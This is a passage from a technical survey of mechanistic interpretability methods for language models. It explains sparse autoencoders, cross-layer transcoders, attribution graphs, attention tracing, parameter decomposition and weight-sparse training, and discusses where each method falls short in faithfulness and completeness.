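ARC's explanations don't have to be readable as long as an algorithm can use them. Most circuit work on large language models instead aims for explanations that people can read. Researchers train a second, more readable model to imitate parts of the original, trace circuits in this replacement model, and accept that it misses some of what the original computes.

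### Sparse autoencoders

Neurons make poor units for a circuit if the network spreads each feature over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for better units. It is a small network that translates an activation x from one layer of the language model into a list of feature values f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from the list:

f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

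JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold, and otherwise turns it into 0. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so x̂ is a constant plus a weighted sum of the active features' directions. The list has many more features than x has dimensions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

where λ is the price of each active feature. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, describe this version. Many older SAEs penalise the sum of the feature values instead of their number, which pushes the values down and makes the rebuilt activations too small.

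SAEs rely on the structural hypotheses that activations are sums of feature directions and that few features are active at once. The second hypothesis is used to choose between descriptions that fit an activation equally well. Suppose an SAE has learned the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could represent it as the third feature alone, or as 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the second. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the sparsity penalty favours the third feature alone because that uses one feature instead of two. If later layers actually read the first two directions separately, this description is wrong, and the training objective does not reflect the error.

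An SAE would return a list of sparse directions even for a network that wasn't organised this way, so getting one is no evidence for the hypotheses. Good evaluation scores are only weak evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values did almost as well as fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same model and data learn substantially different features if they start from different random weights.

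### Transcoders

An SAE describes what an activation contains, but a circuit also has to explain how the network computes one activation from another. This is difficult for MLP layers because they are nonlinear, so one feature's effect on a later one depends on what else is active. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, replacing the nonlinear step with a short list of features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that transcoders did at least as well as SAEs on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

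Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a variant called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads from one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ and a_ℓ holds the values of the features that read from it, the predicted MLP output ŷ_ℓ is

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

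where Dₖ→ℓ holds the directions that the features of layer k write into layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared prediction errors of all the layers plus a penalty on active features. The largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was Anthropic's lightweight commercial model at the time. On average, 88 and 235 of them were active on each token.

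The CLT crosses layers because models often repeat a step. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven features that all meant "Copenhagen", each activating the next. The CLT needed only features in the first layer, because they could write to all the others directly.

### Building a graph for one prompt

If a CLT simply replaces the MLP layers, its errors build up from layer to layer. The best CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original's most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases didn't raise the figure.

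To get closer to the original, Ameisen and colleagues build a separate "local" replacement model for each prompt:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record everything it computes.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which say how much each head attends to each position, at their recorded values. Do the same for the factors that the model uses to rescale the residual stream.
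4. At every layer and position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction as a constant. Each of these corrections is an error node.

The outputs now match the original model's exactly. This is no evidence for the explanation, because the outputs would match even if the CLT were useless and the error nodes supplied everything.

The freezing makes all direct effects between features linear. If feature s has the value a_s, the edge from s to a later feature t has the strength

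A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where w(s→t) adds up all the routes from the directions s writes to the direction t reads, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The sum of the edges into t is the number that t's JumpReLU receives. The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs.

Even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node to add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, then

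B = A + A² + A³ + …

gives the total influence of every node on every other, because A² covers the routes with two steps, A³ those with three, and so on. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 1 in 500 edges. Finally, they group features with similar roles by hand.

One of their prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features for saying that word's first letter, and these activate features for saying "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence. The team suspects it matters mainly by changing where the model attends, which the graph can't show.

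Researchers then test the graph by changing features in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph has a route from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, even though it also has the shortcut.

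Interventions on arithmetic gave less consistent results. For 36 + 59, the graph has one route that estimates the size of the sum and another that works out its last digit. Suppressing the features for the final 6 gave 98 instead of 95, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, while adding 6 to 6 would predict 92. Ameisen and colleagues also found that they had mislabelled several arithmetic features when they relied on ordinary text examples. They thought one feature detected sums ending in 5, but it was for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9. They corrected this by checking all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which isn't possible for a feature like "harmful request".

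### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues score a graph by how much its error nodes contribute. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that goes all the way back to the prompt's tokens instead of starting at an error node. The completeness score considers single steps. It takes the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. (It has nothing to do with completeness under knockouts.)

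Suppose the output gets 80% of its input from a feature F and 20% from an error node, and F gets half of its input from a token and half from another error node. The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. For completeness, the output has weight 1 and F has weight 0.8, which gives

(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.8) = 0.67

On one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", a CLT and ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored similarly for completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but the CLT scored much higher for replacement (0.61 and 0.37). The replacement scores probably differ so much because the CLT's routes are shorter. If every step loses 20% of the influence, two steps keep 64% and four keep 41%.

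Pruning lowers the scores because the removed nodes count as errors. The table shows this for another acronym prompt.

| Share of influence kept when pruning | Completeness | Nodes left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.87 | 236 |
| 90% | 0.83 | 137 |
| 80% (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 70% | 0.58 | 27 |

A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to read than one with 236, but it explains much less. Others have started to use the scores. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a forum post about grouping features automatically, reports averages of 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness on two graphs about capital cities.

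Both scores describe the local replacement model, so they can be high even if the original model works differently. They also don't measure whether anyone learns something from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from these successes. Even in these cases, they think they found only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

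### Why the model attends where it does

The largest known omission is attention. The graph includes the information that heads carry from one position to another, but not why they attended to those positions. For example, given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why the heads attended to that word, which is the central step in induction.

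The same thing happens with multiple-choice questions. Asked when World War II ended, Haiku chose option B, 1945, and according to the graph, it did so because the prompt contained a "B".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at the position that attends, x_q, and at the position it might attend to, x_k:

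score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where W comes from the head's weights. If an SAE describes x_q as features with values aᵢ and directions dᵢ, and x_k as features with values bⱼ and directions dⱼ, then

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ(dᵢᵀ W dⱼ) + terms for constants and errors

Each term in the double sum measures how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. With 100 active features at each position there are 10,000 pairs, so researchers look at the largest terms. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much of each edge in the graph passes through each head, to find which heads are worth examining.

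In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the heads that carry "Sally" forward attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" for these heads only, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested typical names for aunts. On a similar prompt about "Aunt Mary Sue", several kinds of feature pairs contributed independently. This fits the causal scrubbing results on induction, where the simple account of one head matching one previous token explained much less than expected.

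In the multiple-choice question, some heads attend to positions with a "correct answer" feature. Moving this feature to another option made the model choose that option.

In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to suppress between 3% and 10% of all heads. They suspect the hydra effect is the reason, because they needed to suppress fewer than half as many when they stopped the other heads from changing where they attended.

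With the new method, two distant features can be connected by too many routes through successive heads to list. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and connecting only features in neighbouring layers. But SAEs don't bridge the MLP layers as transcoders do, so the edges through those layers are no longer exactly linear and may apply only to the prompt being studied. Another limitation is that the method explains a head's score for each position separately. How much a head attends to one position also depends on its scores for the others, so a full explanation has to include why the head did not attend elsewhere, and so far researchers have to search for this by hand.

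Others analyze the attention computation directly. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions in each token's activation that cause a head to attend to it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space in which heads compare positions into a few readable parts, including one for features that bind words together. Attention layers can be replaced too, as with the multitoken transcoders described in an update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Each transcoder feature uses its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns, so where the heads attend still needs a separate explanation.

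### Dark matter

Researchers use "dark matter" to mean the part of a model that their features don't capture. They measure it in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable.

| What is left over | Reported value | Model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error in the rebuilt MLP outputs, roughly the unexplained variance | 11.5% | 18-layer model |
| The same | 21.7% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Test prompts where the replacement model's top token differs | About 50% | 18-layer model |
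| Influence on the output that starts at error nodes | 39% in one graph | 18-layer model |
| Prompts without a satisfying explanation | About three quarters | Claude 3.5 Haiku |

The variance figure treats every direction in the activations alike, but a direction that hardly varies can still determine the next token. Small errors in each layer can also add up to a large share of the influence. The "Aunt Sally" graph was unsatisfying because attention was frozen, and none of the first three measures accounts for that.

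Error nodes sometimes prevent researchers from tracing what caused a model's output. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku to write malware, using scrambled letters and mixed case, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team couldn't find what had triggered the refusal. Such prompts are unlike most of the text used to train the CLT.

The remainder also makes it hard to tell what a missing feature means. In about half of the rhyming poems Haiku wrote, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the rhyme word active before the line began, which suggests that the model was planning ahead. In the other poems, the model may not have planned, or the CLT may have had no feature for the planned word.

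Some of the dark matter probably consists of features that a larger dictionary would find. O'Neill and his co-authors note that Claude 3 Sonnet can name all the London boroughs, but an SAE with 34 million features had features for only about 60% of them. But a larger dictionary may divide concepts too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. They found that features became more specific as the CLT grew.

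Engels and colleagues (2024) studied the structure of the remainder by trying to predict an SAE's error, x − x̂, from x with a linear map. O'Neill and his co-authors report that a large part of the error is predictable in this way, as we would expect if the SAE had missed some features. If x contains a direction d with strength v and the SAE has no feature for d, then the error contains v·d, and a linear map can often recover v from x. The part that no linear map can predict may need a different kind of explanation.

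However, an SAE's error can be predictable even when its dictionary isn't missing any features. For example, an SAE with a complete dictionary that reconstructed every activation x as 0.9x would have an error of exactly 0.1x.

O'Neill and his co-authors tried to shrink the remainder by narrowing the inputs to be explained. They trained SAEs only on medical questions and answers, about 50 million tokens, using activations from one layer of each of two Gemma 2 models. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general-purpose ones, and a larger share of the remaining error was nonlinear. They conclude that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. This conclusion is too strong, because some nonlinear error remains, and reconstructing an activation doesn't show that the model uses the same features. But a total explanation only has to cover a stated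 set of inputs, and restricting that set does seem to help.

### When the replacement uses another mechanism

A replacement model with no remainder could still be unfaithful. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Most inputs are 0 most of the time. A transcoder trained on this network easily learned the same two features for each input, so it recovered the true mechanism. Olah then added many copies of one example, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), to the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds only to p and outputs all of p at once.

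The sparsity penalty causes this, because three ordinary features would have to be active to handle p correctly, whereas the memorised feature does it alone. The original network treats p like any other input, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network hasn't. Olah found that more repetition and a stronger penalty both make such features more likely, and that the product of the two controls whether they form. In one case, repeating the example until it made up 5% of the data was enough.

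The simplest feature of this kind, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), is 1 on p and writes its value to the first three outputs. The transcoder and the real network agree exactly on p. But if we lower x₁ from 1 to 0.9, the real network outputs (0.9, 1, 1). The feature's value falls to 0.9, so the transcoder outputs (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

Olah's proposed fix is to compare how the outputs respond to small changes. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each output changes with each input. On p, the first three rows and columns are

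| | Network | Transcoder with the memorised feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Output 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Output 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Jacobian matching adds the squared difference between the two tables to the training loss. Computing whole tables would be too expensive for a large model, but for random vectors v with independent standard normal entries, the average of

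‖J_network v − J_transcoder v‖²

is the same number and much cheaper to estimate. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though the directions of the other features for p were still slightly off.

Olah calls the work very preliminary and points out two difficulties. A transcoder can sometimes match the Jacobian artificially, by using features that are barely active but respond strongly to small changes. A perfect match may also be the wrong goal if the network is in superposition. A feature spread over ten neurons would then include small responses that belong to the other features on those neurons, which a good explanation should leave out.

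Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) can be unfaithful in another way, because their features can skip layers. An ordinary transcoder has to reproduce the network's state after every MLP layer from the state just before it, which limits how far the transcoder can diverge from the network. Suppose layer 1 computes h = x AND y, and layer 2 reads h and copies it to the output. Faithful features would form a chain of two, but a CLT can use one feature that detects x AND y and writes to both layers, which lowers the sparsity penalty because fewer features are active. If x and y are both 1 and we set h to 0 between the layers, the network's output changes to 0, while the CLT still gives 1.

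*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this kind of failure in a toy model with known logic. The CLTs rewrote multi-step circuits as sums of single-step circuits and still matched the model's behaviour. This result casts doubt on the short "Copenhagen" graph. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that features for Copenhagen and Denmark may reinforce each other over several layers, which a CLT graph would hide. The shorter routes that improve the replacement score may therefore make the explanation less faithful.

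In real models, the evidence for faithfulness is mixed. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Part of this agreement may be automatic, because the researchers hold MLP outputs fixed across the range of layers where they change a feature, so its direct effects on features there have to match the graph. Later knock-on effects don't have to match, so they are a better test of faithfulness.

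Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably from layer to layer. The graphs are therefore more reliable about the next step than about the long chains of steps that a total explanation needs.

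### Whether neurons are readable after all

Researchers accept these problems because they think neurons are too hard to read. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, published an essay arguing that neurons are far more readable than superposition implies. He presents this as a working hypothesis, and Neel Nanda has objected on grounds of completeness.

If Cammarata is right, circuits made of neurons would have a big advantage. Nobody has to train a replacement for the neurons, so there are no reconstruction errors, and the network certainly computes with them. Superposition could still exist, but neurons would be less confusing than many expected.

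Finding neurons with several meanings also can't settle the hypothesis. Shi, Li and their co-authors point out that such neurons can occur without superposition. If a network stores two features in two neurons, but along directions that don't line up with either neuron, both neurons respond to both features even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Ameisen and colleagues had already compared neurons with transcoders. They found that neurons are easier to interpret when strongly active, so they set all activations below a threshold to 0 and built graphs from the rest. Both kinds of transcoder did substantially better than the thresholded neurons on measures of interpretability and reconstruction, but the team still expected graphs made of neurons to give plenty of interesting insights.

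This comparison shows why completeness is a serious objection. Strong activations may be readable, but the network also uses the weak ones, which are the hardest to read. A complete explanation has to cover them too, because omitting them would again leave part of the network's computation unexplained.

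## Splitting the weights, or training them to be sparse

Transcoders leave a remainder because they replace part of the network. Two other approaches work with the weights directly. Parameter decomposition writes a trained network's weights as a sum of simple parts. Weight-sparse training produces a new network in which almost all the weights are zero, so there are far fewer connections to explain.

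### Many ways to write the same sum

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, tables of numbers that turn one list of activations into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, responds to a single direction v in its input and outputs a multiple of a single direction u, so an input x gives (v · x)u.

Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one parts in many ways. For example, the matrix that returns any pair of numbers unchanged can be split into one part that passes on the first number and another that passes on the second, or into one part for the direction (0.6, 0.8) and another for (−0.8, 0.6). Both sums are exact. But if every input is a multiple of (1, 0) or (0, 1), the first split needs only one part per input, while the second needs both. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for parts that add up to the weights, with only a few needed on any one input.

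Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the idea as attribution-based parameter decomposition in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). They look for the shortest description of the parts in use. In the simplest case, identifying which of C parts is active takes log₂ C bits, and recording how much it contributes takes another α bits. The researcher chooses α, which controls how finely the method divides the network. If α is 0, all the parts merge and the method returns the original network.

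In that first version, each part could take up as much memory as the whole network. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey reduced the memory needed in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) by using rank-one parts of single matrices, called subcomponents. Subcomponents that are always active together can form a larger part. In a toy network with two MLP layers, for example, 50 subcomponents of the output matrices were active together for every input feature, so the paper treats them as a single part of rank 50.

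These methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy networks, including some in superposition and some that don't line up with neurons, heads or layers. Other researchers used the 2025 method to find induction heads in a toy transformer and to decompose one layer of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposed the largest network so far, a language model with 67 million parameters, using a new version called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

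### Finding the parts that can go

VPD learns the subcomponents by repeating these steps on batches of text:

1. For each weight matrix W, calculate the leftover Δ = W − Σ u_c v_cᵀ, where the sum runs over the current subcomponents.
2. Let a helper network read the model's activations and give each subcomponent a causal importance g at each token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent there, and 0 means that we can remove any fraction of it without harm. The leftover always gets 0.
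3. Choose a multiplier m between g and 1 for each subcomponent, and one between 0 and 1 for the leftover. Run the model with the weights Σ m_c u_c v_cᵀ + m_Δ Δ.
4. Compare the output with that of the original model.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the helper network to reduce the loss.

The loss has five terms:

L = β₁ L_adversarial + β₂ L_random + β₃ L_importance + β₄ L_frequency + β₅ L_Δ

The βs set how much each term counts. The first two terms measure the difference between the outputs in step 4. L_random uses random multipliers, while L_adversarial uses multipliers that an optimiser has chosen to make that difference as large as possible. L_importance sums the values of g, each raised to a power p, so it is lower when fewer subcomponents are marked as needed. L_frequency penalises subcomponents that are needed often, and L_Δ keeps the leftover small.

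Researchers in this area call a decomposition "faithful", or more recently "parameter-faithful", if its parts add up to the weights. A decomposition can meet this requirement even if its parts don't correspond to anything the network does. VPD meets it automatically, because step 1 defines Δ as the difference between the weights and the sum of the other parts. Bushnaq and colleagues use "mechanistically faithful" for the stronger requirement that the output stay the same for every permitted choice of multipliers.

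They ask for every choice because the effects of different parts can cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant parts at once would wrongly dismiss them. Removing either one alone changes the logit by 5, which shows that both matter.

The requirement also rules out memorisation. Suppose we make a separate part for each training text, built to give the right output on that text alone, and add one final part so that the parts sum to the weights. If we run each text with only its own part, the outputs match perfectly, even though we never looked at how the network works. This decomposition fails VPD's test because the multipliers switch parts for other texts back on, which makes the output wrong.

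L_frequency addresses the problem that two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. Suppose each mechanism is needed on 500 tokens, with no overlap. L_importance is the same whether they form one part or two. L_frequency multiplies each use by log₂(1 + number of uses), which gives about 1,000 × 9.97 = 9,970 for the combined part and 1,000 × 8.97 = 8,970 for the two separate ones, so it favours splitting them. Bushnaq and colleagues added this term after finding subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, and they are not confident that it is the best measure of simplicity.

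### A small language model in 10,000 parts

The model they decomposed has four layers and 24 weight matrices, not counting its token embeddings. They allowed up to 38,912 subcomponents, but only 9,972 were in use at the end of training. On average, 205 had an importance above 0 per token.

The table shows how well the model predicts new text without the leftover Δ. The last column gives the fraction of training at which the original model reached the same loss.

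| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random multipliers | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

So even the full set of subcomponents doesn't quite reproduce the model, and the ones counted as needed perform like a model early in its training.

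Adversarial multipliers do more damage. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for the worst multipliers, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. The search can only reduce subcomponents that the helper network rates as at least partly removable, so some of those ratings must be wrong when taken together. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because an adversary can combine many tiny irrelevant effects into a large one, much as the structureless errors did in the compact proofs. They don't know how much robustness is enough.

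VPD improves on transcoders in other respects. When the researchers varied the maximum number of subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD always used between 6,500 and 7,000 (by a slightly different count). The number of transcoder features grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary, as features split into more specific ones. VPD also lost less accuracy for a given number of active parts, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both kinds of model on the same objectives.

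VPD can also decompose attention, which transcoder graphs usually take as given. One pair of subcomponents in layer 1 makes several heads attend to recent tokens. Subtracting this pair's contribution from the attention scores eliminated attention to recent tokens in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong. Analyzing one head at a time would have split this mechanism into several pieces.

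### Six parts or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for the subcomponents that matter for a single prediction. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for a small circuit twice, once with random and adversarial multipliers and once by reducing each subcomponent to its importance value. The second method is close to how most circuit searches work. The table shows the probability each circuit gave "her" under different tests.

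| Circuit | Multipliers equal to importance | Random multipliers | Adversarial multipliers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The small circuit is easy to explain. Four of its subcomponents carry information about the gender of "princess" to the next position, and the other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. These are also the two main pathways in the larger circuit. The small circuit still works if we replace "princess" with "lady".

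However, when run alone, both circuits are more confident than the full model. A total explanation would have to account for why the model gives "her" a probability of only 0.586, and the six subcomponents can't do this. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, these subcomponents don't suppress the pathways that favour other words. Running the subcomponents alone hides this because those pathways are switched off.

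An experiment on brackets shows how misleading this can be. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the circuit's layer 1 attention outputs from the full model lowered the probability to 0.015. Removing the same subcomponents from a circuit of 158 subcomponents and running the rest alone left the probability at about 1. The circuit showed the same dependence only with adversarial multipliers, which gave a probability of 0.021.

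This adds to the doubts about the subgraphs Chen and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, but it doesn't prove that the larger circuits are right. The circuit of 150 still loses some of its probability under adversarial multipliers, and the researchers don't claim to understand all of it.

### Whether an exact sum explains everything

With the leftover included, the sum equals the 24 matrices exactly, but it isn't a total explanation of the model's behaviour.

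One reason is that the outputs of the parts don't sum to the output of the whole. Suppose one subcomponent contributes 3 to the input of a ReLU neuron and another contributes −2. The neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but given each contribution separately it would output 3 and 0, which sum to 3. To explain the neuron, we have to say how the parts interact. Bushnaq and colleagues use attribution graphs of the subcomponents, but we can't calculate the model's output from such a graph. They say their explanations are incomplete for this reason. Early results suggest that the interactions may be simpler than they could have been.

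The decomposition also leaves out the token embeddings, which contain more than half of the model's parameters. It does not describe the leftover, which accounts for the difference between a loss of 2.72 and one of 2.71.

VPD makes fewer assumptions than a transcoder, because every combination of its parts is a possible setting of the original network's weights. But it still assumes that rank-one matrices are good building blocks, that each input needs few of them, and that its penalties measure simplicity. The method would return subcomponents even if these assumptions were false, but the helper network would probably have to mark many more of them as needed. The average of 205 is therefore some evidence that the model uses few parts at a time, though the adversarial results suggest that the true number is higher.

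VPD may also leave backup subcomponents off the list of needed parts, just as ordinary circuit searches do. If two subcomponents do the same job, the decomposition can pass every test with only one of them marked as needed, and the penalty on importance favours marking only one.

To check whether the subcomponents do what they appear to do, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one by hand. It responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)", and they changed its output direction so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects on other text. A standard fine-tuning method did better when given 947 examples, and the researchers say they picked a task that suited their method.

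### Making the network sparse from the start

Parameter decomposition searches a given network for simple parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead train the network so that the assumption of sparsity is closer to true. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, and they gradually lower the number they keep. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also keep only about a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

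The one exception to sparsity is a full table that scores each possible next token based on the current token alone. The table is easy to interpret, and it stores common word pairs so that the sparse weights don't have to.

The models learn to write Python code. To measure how easy they are to interpret, Gao and his co-authors wrote 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit, using averages over the training data. The nodes are individual neurons and individual channels of the attention heads and the residual stream, and each edge is one nonzero weight.

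On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model (one with mostly nonzero weights) that predicted code equally well. When the researchers removed a circuit and left everything else running, the model did badly on the task.

They interpreted three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. Another circuit tracks whether a variable is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type, and a later head uses the name to find this place and copies the type.

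### Counting brackets by taking an average

The third circuit decides whether a Python list should end with "]" or "]]", depending on whether it is inside another list. It works like this:

1. The embedding of "[" activates three channels of the residual stream.
2. In layer 2, an attention head combines these channels into one value that detects open brackets. The head attends about equally to every token so far, so it outputs the average of this value. The result goes into residual channel 1249 and serves as a measure of nesting depth.
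3. In layer 4, another head compares the depth with a threshold. If the depth is high enough, the head raises the logit for "]]".

The network's weakness is that it averages instead of counting. Suppose the detector is 1 on "[" and 0 on all other tokens, and the threshold is 0.15. After 10 tokens, a flat list gives 1/10 = 0.1 and a nested list gives 2/10 = 0.2, so the network classifies both correctly.

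If a comment with an unmatched "[" is added before the flat list, so that there are 12 tokens and two open brackets, the average is 2/12 = 0.17, and the network should wrongly answer "]]". If the nested list is lengthened until there are 20 tokens, the average falls to 2/20 = 0.1, and the network should wrongly answer "]".

Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions (the numbers above are only for illustration). Long lists caused errors in the complete sparse model as well as in the isolated circuit, and the model's errors followed the value of channel 1249. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a good score on the original task, because the explanation predicted mistakes on inputs not used to find the circuit. The explanation also accounts for errors, which most of the circuits for indirect object identification failed to do.

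However, the explanation covers few of these components' connections. The circuit diagram shows 4 edges, while the six channels the circuit uses have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The description also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. For example, layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, which apparently amplifies the signal from layer 2. The researchers removed this contribution and scaled up the signal to compensate. They checked that this was reasonable, but warn that such rescaling can hide superposition.

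For closing strings, the explanation uses 9 of 41 edges. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit just by following the connections. They think that finding the circuit for brackets this way would be difficult, and that it might also be difficult for variable types.

### How much of a sparse network is readable

A circuit for one task gives little information about the other edges, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights on ordinary text. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to identify these places. If the program is right, restoring the weight only at the places the program identifies should undo most of the damage (they required at least 75%), and restoring it everywhere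 else should undo little (at most 25%). They also checked that the program held on new text.

| Model | Nonzero MLP weights with a reliable description |
| --- | --- |
| Sparse model trained on code, from Gao and colleagues | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps a lot, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still failed the test. Even a description that passes specifies only when a weight matters, not what it does in those cases.

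The circuits may be less faithful than they look, because the mask search can put together a working circuit for a task the network never learned. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. He then ran the mask search on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10.

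In another test, the right pronoun depended on the first of two names, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". In the examples Drori used for the search, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Of 100 searches, 77 reached the target loss. When both names had the same gender, many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability, while the full model gave it 81% on average. These circuits used the shortcut, which the full model doesn't rely on.

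Drori also found nodes whose meaning changed once he removed the rest of the network. One distinguished questions from statements inside the circuit but not in the full model.

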